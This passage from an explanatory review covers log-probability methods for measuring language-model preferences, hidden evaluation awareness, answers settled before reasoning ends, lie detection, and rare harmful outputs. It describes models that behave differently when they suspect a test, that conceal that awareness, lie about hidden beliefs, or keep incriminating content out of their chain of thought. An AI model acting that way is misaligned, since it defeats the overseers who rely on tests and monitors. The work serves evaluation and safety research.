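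They then looked for a single scale of value that would explain all the choices. Their model treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ, its utility, and a variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a utility of 1.0, y has 0.5 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(0.5), or 0.69. A good fit to choices held back from the fitting means that the preferences are roughly consistent with one ranking.

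The fit improved with model size. Circular preferences, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. The fitted scale also implied exchange rates that no single reply contains. GPT-4o's implied rate was roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and its own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

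A large exchange rate of this kind can come from a moderate preference if utility rises slowly with quantity. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N units of a good as a × ln(N) + b. As an invented example, suppose two groups have the same slope, a = 0.2, and their values of b differ by 0.46. The model is then indifferent between one life in the favoured group and ten in the other, because 0.2 × ln(10) = 0.46. But if the combined variance of the two utilities is 1, it would choose the favoured group only 68% of the time when the numbers are equal. Any such ratio should therefore be reported with the underlying choice frequencies.

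Order effects remained even in the best models. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". The researchers interpret these default answers as a way of expressing indifference. For example, when GPT-4o had to choose between a car and a sum of money, it chose the car in both orders if the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders if it was $10,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. Treating "always A" as a 50–50 preference also made the fitted utilities noticeably better at predicting other choices.

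Log-probs could help here because ten samples can't distinguish a probability of 0.99 from 0.999. Suppose an option has a probability of 0.999 when listed first and 0.01 when listed second. Ten samples in each order would most likely all show "A", and the evaluator would record indifference. Averaging the log-odds gives a preference of 0.76 for the option. That preference may be an artefact, because averaging assumes that position shifts the log-odds equally in both orders, which is hardest to defend near 0 and 1. Varying the sum of money could test this, since if the preference were real, the model should be indifferent at a different sum.

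### Decisions compared with self-descriptions

In *Utility Engineering*, the models compared outcomes that were mostly certain. Real decisions usually involve uncertainty, so a cautious choice may come from a strong dislike of errors or from doubt about the facts. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research separated these two explanations in four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition. Separately, they asked it to diagnose illness, diagnose no illness or defer. Like Mazeika's group, they used the models' written answers rather than log-probs.

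Let p be the stated probability of illness. The expected penalty for diagnosing illness is (1 − p) times the penalty for a false positive, and the expected penalty for diagnosing no illness is p times the penalty for a false negative. Deferring has a fixed penalty. If the penalties are 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring, the best choice is "no illness" below p = 0.125, deferral between 0.125 and 0.5, and "illness" above 0.5. The analysts worked backwards from the probabilities at which a model made each choice to estimate the relative penalties that would best explain its decisions, allowing for random variation.

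They also asked the models to state the costs they would use. The table shows how often each model's actual decision matched the best choice under the two sets of costs:

| Model | Costs stated by the model | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

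The fitted costs have an advantage because the analysts chose them to match these decisions. Some models also deferred in almost every case, and a very low cost of deferral will match those decisions without showing much about how the models weigh errors. Even so, self-descriptions that match a quarter of decisions are a poor guide. They generally overstated how much more weight the models gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm.

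The fitted costs also depended on the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own stated probability to the question, the models became more decisive and behaved as though deferral had a higher cost. The match between decisions and fitted costs rose to 85–100%. So a preference can be consistent within one format and still change when the prompt presents the same facts differently. Errors in the stated probabilities had much less effect. Random changes of about 10% moved the median cost ratios by no more than 2.5%.

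These two studies collected many written choices from models and found patterns that the models' direct statements omitted. This weakens the case for log-probs as the main source of evidence about hidden preferences.

### When the likeliest letter is not the written answer

The main objection to reading preferences from the first token comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*. They gave six chat models multiple-choice questions and recorded two answers to each. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest log-prob at the start of the reply. The written answer was the option the model chose in its full reply, which a trained classifier extracted. If the two always agreed, the letter probabilities would be an easy substitute for reading replies.

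They often disagreed. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam used in the GPT-4 calibration plots, with a prompt that asked for "a single letter", the results were:

| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
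| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Similar overall accuracy can hide disagreement between the two methods. For Mistral 7B v0.1, their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, but the methods disagree on about one question in seven.

Survey questions are closer to a test of preferences, because they have no correct answer. On 414 questions about public issues, the mismatch was 66.2% for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the 70B version. The team also compared four prompts: a loose instruction to select one option, a request for only a single letter, an instruction to start with a single letter, and a prompt that showed a sample question and answer. Moving from the loose instruction to the strictest one reduced the mismatch in every model except Mistral 7B v0.2.

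In five of the six models, the first-token answer disagreed with the written answer more often when the prompt included a sample answer than when it used the strictest instruction. The sample ended with "Answer: C", and Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was then "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strict instruction, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. The written answers were spread much more evenly across the options. An evaluator who relied on the log-probs alone would have reported strong opinions that were really an effect of one letter in the prompt.

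Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested which of the two answers is more stable. They added typos to exam questions, swapped letters and words, and reordered the options, then measured the entropy of the answers across repeated runs, where lower values mean more consistent answers. Reordering the options had the largest effect:

| Model | Answers that differ | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written |
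|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The written answers were also more stable than the first-token answers under typos and swapped words, again except for Mistral, where the two were about equal. In another test, the team added the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". In the worst case, this changed nearly 70% of a model's first-token answers, far more than its written ones.

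Stable answers can be misleading, though. Llama 2 7B had no measurable selection bias in its written answers to the exam's 895 questions on moral scenarios because it refused all of them. These refusals do not show which option the model would choose.

### Causes of the mismatch

The most likely answer letter can differ from the answer a model writes, usually because the reply began with something other than an answer letter. Both teams used greedy decoding, so if a letter had been the most likely first token, the reply would have opened with it and the two answers would almost always have matched. When the reply begins with something else, the first-token method still compares the letters' probabilities, even if they are tiny.

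Suppose a model is asked to choose between A and B, and the probabilities for its first token are 0.60 for "Sure", 0.37 for "I", 0.02 for "A" and 0.01 for "B". Rescaling the last two to sum to 1 gives A a preference of 0.67, but this describes only the 3% of replies that would begin with "A" or "B". A reply that begins with "Sure" may go on to choose B, and one that begins with "I" may be a refusal. The rescaled figure shows only which letter the model would favor if it had to begin its reply with one of the two.

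Opening phrases account for many of these mismatches. Llama 2 often began with a polite sentence, and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" before giving the letter. Refusals are another major cause, though many mismatches had nothing to do with safety. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the survey questions, either by selecting an option labelled "Refused" or by declining in its own words.

When a reply doesn't start with an option letter, position bias can decide which letter gets the highest first-token probability. If the content of the options has little effect on these probabilities, a slight bias toward "A" or toward a letter used in an example is enough to put one letter ahead. This is probably why the first-token answers were so sensitive to the order of the options.

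A model can word the same choice in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris", so comparing only the probabilities of the letters can also miss part of a choice's total probability. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.30, "B" with 0.35 and "Option" with 0.35. B is more likely if we count only the letters. But if "Option" leads to "Option A" in five cases out of seven, the total for A is 0.30 + (0.35 × 5/7) = 0.55.

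All of these experiments used fairly small open models from 2023 and 2024. Larger models in the Llama 2 family had less mismatch, so newer systems that follow instructions better may have even less. With reasoning models, the evaluator has to read the answer letter's probability after the chain of thought, and the chain of thought largely determines that probability.

### Repairs and their limits

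The simplest fix is to read the token where the answer appears. *Look at the Text* used the second token for Llama 2, whose responses start with a space, and the third for Gemma. The answers read from these tokens were slightly more robust than before, but still less robust than the answers in the text. A fixed position works only if the model always starts its responses in the same way.

The same study tested PriDe, a method that estimates how much a model favours each option letter regardless of content and removes this bias from the probabilities. PriDe reduced Mistral's selection bias and improved its accuracy. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, where more than half of the answers differed, the written answers were still less biased than the corrected log-probs. Removing a preference for "A" can't recover a choice that the model would express later in the reply.

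An evaluator can also drop the letters and use forced scoring, which reads the probability of each complete answer. This avoids letter bias but favours short answers. Suppose an agent can either "shut down" or "ask the operator for permission first". The two tokens of the first answer have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, and the six tokens of the second have 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.18 for "shut down" and 0.087 for asking permission, so the shorter answer scores higher.

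Length correction uses the average log-probability per token instead. The averages correspond to per-token probabilities of 0.42 for "shut down" and 0.67 for asking permission, so the order reverses. Neither result is obviously right, because the product penalises longer wordings and the average rewards predictable words. If which option scores higher depends on whether the evaluator applies the correction, the scores don't establish a preference. *My Answer is C* did not test whole-answer scoring, but it expresses doubt that this method is reliable either and calls for studies that compare it directly with written answers.

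Comparing the same answer in two contexts avoids much of this difficulty. In the dialect experiments, the word "lazy" was the same after both texts, so its length, its spelling and the model's general tendency to produce it couldn't explain the difference in probability. A monitor could compare the probability of "approve" for two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This would show whether the name affects the decision, but not whether the model would approve either loan.

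The most dependable check is to let the model write its replies and compare them with the log-probabilities. An evaluator could sample replies to a few hundred of the questions and use log-probabilities for the rest only if the two methods rarely disagree. The evaluator also needs a reliable way to identify the choice in each written reply. On survey replies, searching for an option letter identified the choice correctly only 55% of the time, while a trained classifier reached 99%. When models refuse, there may be no written choice to compare.

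### When a probability counts as a preference

A letter probability is reasonable evidence of a preference if the letters hold most of the probability at that position and the favoured option stays ahead when the evaluator changes the order and the labels. The option from the first example, with 0.7 in one order and 0.4 in the other, fails this test. A small change to the prompt could easily shift its combined score of 0.56. Mazeika and colleagues checked their fitted utilities in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini across seven languages, several phrasings and different pairs of labels, and found high correlations. That supports the general ranking, but particular pairs could still change order, since each correlation covers hundreds of outcomes.

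A choice that reflects a preference should also depend on what is at stake. GPT-4o switched from the car to the money as the sum rose from $1,000 to $10,000, which is good evidence that the amounts affected its choice. If a model kept answering "A" whatever the sum, the format would be a more likely explanation than a preference. The dialect results meet a similar standard, because changing one feature of the text shifted the probabilities in the same direction across many prompts and models.

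A safety monitor also needs the measured preference to predict what the model does elsewhere, and this requirement is harder to meet. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and checked whether the written choice was the outcome with the highest fitted utility. In the largest models, it was in just over 60% of cases. They also retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model so that its probabilities for "A" and "B" matched the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of its open answers that matched the outcome with the highest fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. A developer can therefore improve a model's forced-choice results considerably while those results remain a weak predictor of its free-form decisions.

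When a model refuses in text but the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters still favour one option, the refusal is better evidence of how it will behave under that prompt. The probabilities may indicate which option it would choose if another prompt led it to answer. An evaluator can test this by finding a prompt that the model does answer and checking whether it chooses the same option.

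## Do token probabilities reveal suspicions and decisions the model does not voice?

Evaluators usually test a model's choices to predict what it will do with real users. The prediction can fail if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by having a second model read the chain of thought and flag remarks such as "this looks like a test". But a rollout contains only the words that were sampled, so this method misses a suspicion that the model nearly wrote down. Token probabilities might show that suspicion. They might also show that a model had settled on an answer long before its reasoning reached one, or that it has just lied.

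### How recognising a test can spoil it

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for grading scripts during tests and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and inserting it reduced it. A good test result may therefore depend partly on the model's belief that it is being tested.

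Researchers disagree about the size of this effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or deleting remarks about testing changed the answers only slightly, if at all.

Counting the remarks can also give the wrong trend in test awareness. Donnelly and colleagues report a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, but the rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the question may prompt the model to notice something it had missed.

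### The logit monitor

In 2026, Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, introduced a method for detecting suspicion that a model has neither voiced nor been asked about. His logit monitor uses forced scoring. At each sentence boundary in the chain of thought, it appends "The user might be testing" to the text so far and runs the model once over the added words. It then multiplies their token probabilities to get the probability of the whole phrase at that point. A prompt's score is the highest probability at any boundary in any of its rollouts.

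Suppose each word is one token and the five probabilities are 0.05, 0.30, 0.02, 0.50 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0000015, so sampling from that point would produce the sentence about once in 670,000 attempts. The monitor only has to rank prompts, so even a probability this small is useful if it is ten times higher than the probability for another prompt.

A judge that reads text has much less information for ranking prompts, because it can only label each rollout as mentioning a test or not. Suppose that, with one rollout per prompt, it flags 10% of test prompts and no ordinary ones. The other 90% then tie with the ordinary prompts at zero. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55. More rollouts break the ties, but each one requires generating a full chain of thought.

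Aranguri's main experiment used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test prompts came from Fortress, a benchmark of national security and public safety risks, and the ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table shows how well each method separated the two sets:

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
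| "The user might be testing", before any reasoning | 0 | 0.74 |
| "This is clearly a test", before any reasoning | 0 | 0.83 |
| "The user might be testing", highest value in the reasoning | 1 | 0.79 |
| Judge that reads the chains of thought | 100 | 0.75 |

The monitor also predicted which Fortress prompts would produce at least one remark about testing in 100 rollouts. Before any reasoning, its AUROC was 0.77 with the first sentence and 0.83 with the second. The monitor did better with one rollout than the judge did with ten. It also did better with one rollout than the judge did with 100 when Aranguri replaced Kimi with Qwen 3 32B, and when he replaced Fortress with opening prompts from Petri, Anthropic's tool for exploring risky behaviour. The Petri result may be too favourable, because those prompts included a system prompt and the WildChat ones did not.

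Using scores available before the model does any reasoning, test designers can check a draft prompt with one short computation and rewrite it if it looks artificial, instead of sampling and reading dozens of replies each time.

Within Fortress, whether a rollout mentioned a test explained only 0.4% of the variance in the monitor's score, compared with 24.9% for whether its prompt ever produced such a rollout. Excluding all rollouts that mentioned a test lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02 on both tasks. The score therefore seems to measure how much suspicion a prompt tends to raise, while whether a particular rollout mentions a test is largely chance.

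The score can't replace the text of a rollout. Earlier experiments by Aranguri and Joseph Bloom found that sentences about being tested caused Kimi to refuse more Fortress requests. If writing such a sentence changes what the model does next, two rollouts with the same score can end differently when only one contains it, and an evaluator has to read them to find out which.

### What the score measures

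Fortress and WildChat prompts differ in subject as well as origin. Fortress requests concern dangerous subjects, which may make "The user might be testing" more likely whoever sends them. The phrase is also ambiguous, because it could continue with "my limits", which could describe a real user trying to get round the safety rules as well as an evaluator. The AUROC of 0.79 therefore shows that the sentence is more likely after Fortress prompts, but not that the model has recognised a test.

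The prediction within Fortress is better evidence because all the prompts come from one benchmark. It links the score to later remarks about testing, but not to whether those suspicions are correct. The score is also somewhat specific to testing. On Fortress, the probability of "The user might be testing" correlated at 0.59 with that of "This is clearly a test", but at only 0.08 with that of "This is a fictional scenario". If the monitor simply reacted to odd prompts, all three probabilities would likely rise together. A stricter experiment would match each test prompt with a real request on the same subject, as Hofmann and colleagues matched texts in two dialects.

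The labels are also imperfect, because WildChat users sometimes try out jailbreaks and their prompts can look like tests. When Donnelly and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on WildChat, it voiced a suspicion that the prompt was meant to evaluate it in 9.5% of cases and remarked that the question looked like a test in 7.5%. Even a perfect detector of awareness would give some of these "ordinary" prompts high scores, which would lower its AUROC.

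Aranguri chose "The user might be testing" because Kimi often writes it. About 13% of the sentences that the judge flagged on Fortress began that way. The same sentence worked for Qwen, but another model may use different wording. Rare sentences can also be useful. Only 0.2% of the flagged sentences began with "This is clearly a test", yet it gave the best score before any reasoning. For Petri, Aranguri reported the sentence with the stronger signal. Evaluators should choose the wording on one set of prompts and measure its performance on another, or they will overstate how well the method works.

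Subtracting the log-prob of a contrasting sentence, such as "I am in deployment", might correct the topic problem. If a dangerous subject doubled the probability of both sentences, the difference would stay the same. Aranguri tried this for a few hours without a positive result. He suspects the right sentence is hard to find because models rarely say that a conversation is real. Kimi sometimes writes "This is a genuine request", but usually after it has raised a doubt, so that phrase is also a sign of suspicion.

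### Models that conceal their awareness

The logit monitor relies on the sentence becoming more probable when the model suspects a test, even if the model never writes it. Training could break that link. If a developer used direct preference optimisation to discourage remarks about testing, deliberately or not, the training would probably lower the probability that the monitor measures. Aranguri did not test models that had learned to conceal their awareness of being tested.

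Donnelly and colleagues built such a model from Qwen3.5-27B. They first trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose models add the symbol "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to mention tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The model still wrote the symbol in its answers, which marked awareness that its reasoning left out. On MMLU exam questions, with a prompt that identified the model as one of the fictional company's, it wrote the symbol in 99.7% of replies but remarked on being given a test question in only 17.0%, compared with 34.5% for the original Qwen. When the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the model wrote the symbol in less than 1% of replies.

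The team then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared, on four datasets. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.661. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, reached 0.632. The Jacobian lens translates activations from the middle layers into vocabulary and adds up the probability of words about evaluation. It is the method most similar to the logit monitor, and it reached 0.717. On one dataset, all three methods scored between 0.51 and 0.53.

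The team didn't test a logit monitor on this model, so these results provide little evidence of how well one would work. The model was also sensitive mainly to exam-like formats. It wrote the symbol in only 5.0% of its replies to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so it is a poor proxy for a model that becomes suspicious when someone asks about weapons.

A model can also behave differently in a test when its reasoning never mentions one. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often in test-like contexts. They resampled parts of the reasoning until no detectable remark about testing remained. The main model, a version of Nemotron, still used type hints more often in tests, by a gap of 7.0%. In a smaller replication with Qwen3.5, the gap was 65.3%.

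Ordinary models show a similar mismatch between activations and words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. In each, a linear probe at the best layer separated test prompts from WildChat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction in the activations. These probes have the same topic problem as the logit monitor, since their test prompts came from an honesty benchmark. If a probe and a logit monitor disagreed about a prompt, that alone wouldn't show which was wrong.

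### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

The answer token's probability is usually near 1 by the end of the reasoning, so an evaluator who wants to know when the answer became likely has to force an answer earlier. The evaluator cuts the reasoning after a given sentence, adds the marker that ends the thinking stage and a phrase such as "The answer is", and reads the probabilities of the options. Repeating this after every sentence shows how each option's probability changes during the reasoning.

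Suppose an agent has to choose between deleting some files and asking for permission, and it writes two paragraphs comparing the options. If we force it to answer before it starts reasoning, the probability of deletion is 0.92, and if we force it to answer after any sentence, the probability is at least 0.90. These probabilities suggest that the model would have deleted the files at any point, although someone who read only the text would think the choice had been open.

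*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to Qwen3 models. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the most probable option after each sentence, and for search tasks they let the model write out its query. Averaged over all datasets, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. The model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. In tool-selection tasks, the choice almost never changed.

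The gap between what forced answers and the written reasoning reveal depends greatly on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with the predictions of another language model, which read the chain of thought up to the same point and could say that no answer was clear yet. The comparison used MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The table shows the average difference between the rates at which the two methods became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means that the text became informative about as fast as the forced answers did.

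| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.334 | 0.185 |

On the easier questions, forced answers usually matched the final answer from the beginning, but the reader could not tell that answer from the text until later. On the harder ones, forced answers started near chance and improved gradually, so the models needed the reasoning to reach their answers. This contrast is almost complete for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, where some of the reasoning on hard questions also revealed the answer later than the forced answers did.

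Boppana and colleagues call the gap "performative" reasoning, which may suggest more pretence than the data show. A forced answer is what the model would say if it had to stop reasoning, but the model might still be checking that answer, as a person who knows the capital of Australia might before replying. Checking can improve accuracy. When Datta and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the answer seemed stable, they used 500 fewer tokens per question, but accuracy fell by 2%. Single readings are also noisy. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer briefly switched and switched back about three times per chain, so the researchers also ran a version that accepted a new answer only after it had persisted for several sentences.

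Some of the text tracks the model's uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in replies where activation probes detected large shifts in the expected answer. A lack of reconsideration in the text and a flat curve of forced answers are therefore both evidence that the model settled on its answer early.

The result for tool choice is the most relevant to agents because a tool call is an action. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found more direct evidence in activations, where a linear probe could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning then often justified the new choice. A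 written justification is therefore weak evidence of why an agent acted. Forced tool calls would be easier to obtain than activations, but an early reading only predicts the choice, and reasoning can still change it, as it did on the hard science questions.

### Lie detection from the probability of "yes"

The oldest of these methods tries to detect a lie from the model's answers to unrelated questions. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted a false answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer under a normal prompt. After a suspected lie, their detector asks a fixed set of yes/no questions, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" or "Please pick randomly between yes and no". It resets the conversation after each question so that no answer influences the next. A simple classifier, trained on 1,792 true and false answers from GPT-3.5, then uses the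 responses to estimate the probability that the model lied.

The classifier can use either the answers or the difference between the log-probs of "yes" and "no". If a lie lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.55, the most likely answer is still "yes" and the text doesn't change. The log-prob difference falls from 0.85 to 0.20. The table compares the two inputs on kinds of lies that were absent from the training data:

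| Type of lie and questions asked | AUROC, log-probs | AUROC, answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lies told to reach a goal, questions about lying | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Lies told to reach a goal, ambiguous questions | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Lies about one topic, ambiguous questions | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Agreeing with a user's error, questions about lying | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Agreeing with a user's error, ambiguous questions | 0.53 | 0.57 |

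Pacchiardi and colleagues found that log-probs were better in nearly all their comparisons. They suggest that repeated sampling could approximate log-probs, but did not test this. They also warn that some settings would need a different threshold. Setting one requires labelled examples, which may not be available for an unfamiliar model.

The detector seems to respond more to a disposition to lie than to the lie itself. Its score correlated with the chance that the model would lie in later answers, with coefficients from 0.84 to 0.96. It could therefore flag a model that had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so, and miss one that had lied once and was then told to be truthful.

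In 2023 the detector also worked on several models that the team had fine-tuned to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set a harder test in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. They trained 13 reasoning models to hide something from the user and checked each model's chain of thought for the hidden belief. One model believed the user was a woman and chose feminine forms when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked.

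The log-prob detector worked on models prompted to lie, and across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, it tended to work better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, however, the log-prob detector and an earlier activation probe both fell to a balanced accuracy of 0.52 or less. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores about 0.5. A new probe, trained on replies to the question "Did you lie?", reached 0.65. The earlier detectors may have done worse on the trained models because the lies were narrow, since a model that hides one fact has little reason to answer unrelated questions differently. Narrowness can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 detector worked well on models instructed to lie about a single topic.

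A judge that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had verified the hidden beliefs by finding them in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. This makes reading the chain of thought alone less dependable, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

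## Do safety tests that read a few replies miss rare harmful ones?

Most safety tests collect only one or a few replies per prompt, so they can miss rare harmful ones. Deployed models answer billions of prompts a day, so a harmful reply too rare to appear in a test can still reach many users. The elicitation probability is the probability that a single sampled reply to a given prompt shows a specified behaviour. Log-probs offer several ways to estimate this probability when it is too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

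### What a clean test rules out

Suppose each reply to a prompt has a probability p of 0.001 of showing a harmful behaviour. The probability that none of n replies shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 replies this is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.905, so about nine tests in ten would find nothing. A test with 1,000 replies would still miss the behaviour 37% of the time.

If none of n sampled replies is harmful, the 95% upper bound on p, the probability of a harmful reply, is the value at which that result would have had a 5% chance. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and because ln 0.05 is about −3, it is close to 3/n. A hundred therefore only bring the bound down to about 3%, and bringing it down to one in a million takes three million harmless replies. Even if p were one in a million, a service that answered the prompt a million times would produce one harmful reply on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least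 one.

If the test draws one reply to each of 1,000 different prompts, the bound applies to the average over those prompts. Suppose one prompt produces a harmful reply half the time and the other 999 never do. The average is 0.0005, which is below the bound of 0.003, yet the test has a 50% chance of missing that prompt.

A prompt that would produce harmful text in 40% of sampled replies can look safe under greedy decoding. Scholten and colleagues have raised the same problem for tests of whether a model has forgotten something.

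### Ten thousand replies to every request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much safety tests miss when they read only a few replies. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak or other trick added, to five open safety-trained models. For each request they recorded the greedy reply and 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1. A small judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

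| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, a greedy test would have found about five problem requests, while repeated sampling found around 230. Small tests can also rank models in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with fewer replies per request, but looked less safe at about 1,000.

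The right-hand column roughly counts the requests whose elicitation probability is above one in 10,000, so it does not show that Llama-3.1-8B usually helps with harmful requests. A request with an elicitation probability of 0.001 is practically certain to appear in that column, one at 0.0001 has a 63% chance and one at 0.00001 about 10%. Someone who sends a request near the one-in-10,000 level once will almost always get a refusal, but a script that sends it all day will get some harmful replies, and so will a few of a million users who each send it once.

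### A judge that is wrong once in 10,000

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then 10,000 harmless replies to a request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The judge would flag about 63% of requests even if the model never wrote anything harmful, which is very close to the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. Few evaluators would notice a false-alarm rate this low, and it would be excellent for almost any other use of a judge.

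Angell and colleagues list judge errors as a limitation, but they report no audit of how often their judge raised false alarms. If it erred at the same rate on every request, false alarms could account for at most the 17.9% they found flagged for Olmo-3-7B, so the false-alarm rate on that model's replies would be at most about one in 50,000. The rate could be higher for another model, because some models refuse in one line while others write a long warning that discusses the subject and is easier to mistake for help.

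False alarms affect shorter runs less. In a separate test on 100 of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply within 100 attempts to 11% of them, and Qwen2.5-7B to 17%. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 replies, only about 1% of requests would be wrongly flagged over 100 attempts. So it is fairly safe to conclude that greedy decoding misses many requests that can produce harmful replies. The exact figures for 10,000 replies are less certain.

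The doubtful cases are requests for which the judge flagged only one or two of the 10,000 replies. A person could audit these by reading all the flagged replies in a day or two. Harmful replies that the judge missed are much harder to find, since they are scattered among millions that it did not flag.

### Drawing from a less safe model

Sampling 10,000 replies to each of 313 requests means generating 3.1 million replies per model. Importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events, can give a similar estimate from far fewer replies. The evaluator draws replies from a second model that writes harmful ones more often, then uses log-probabilities to correct for the difference between the two models.

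Let p(x) be the probability that the target model writes the reply x, and q(x) the probability that the second model writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all harmful replies:

risk = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged, but the right-hand side is now an average over replies from the second model. The evaluator can therefore sample k replies from that model and compute

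estimate = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The reply's weight is the ratio p(x)/q(x), which is below 1 when the second model is more likely than the target to write the reply.

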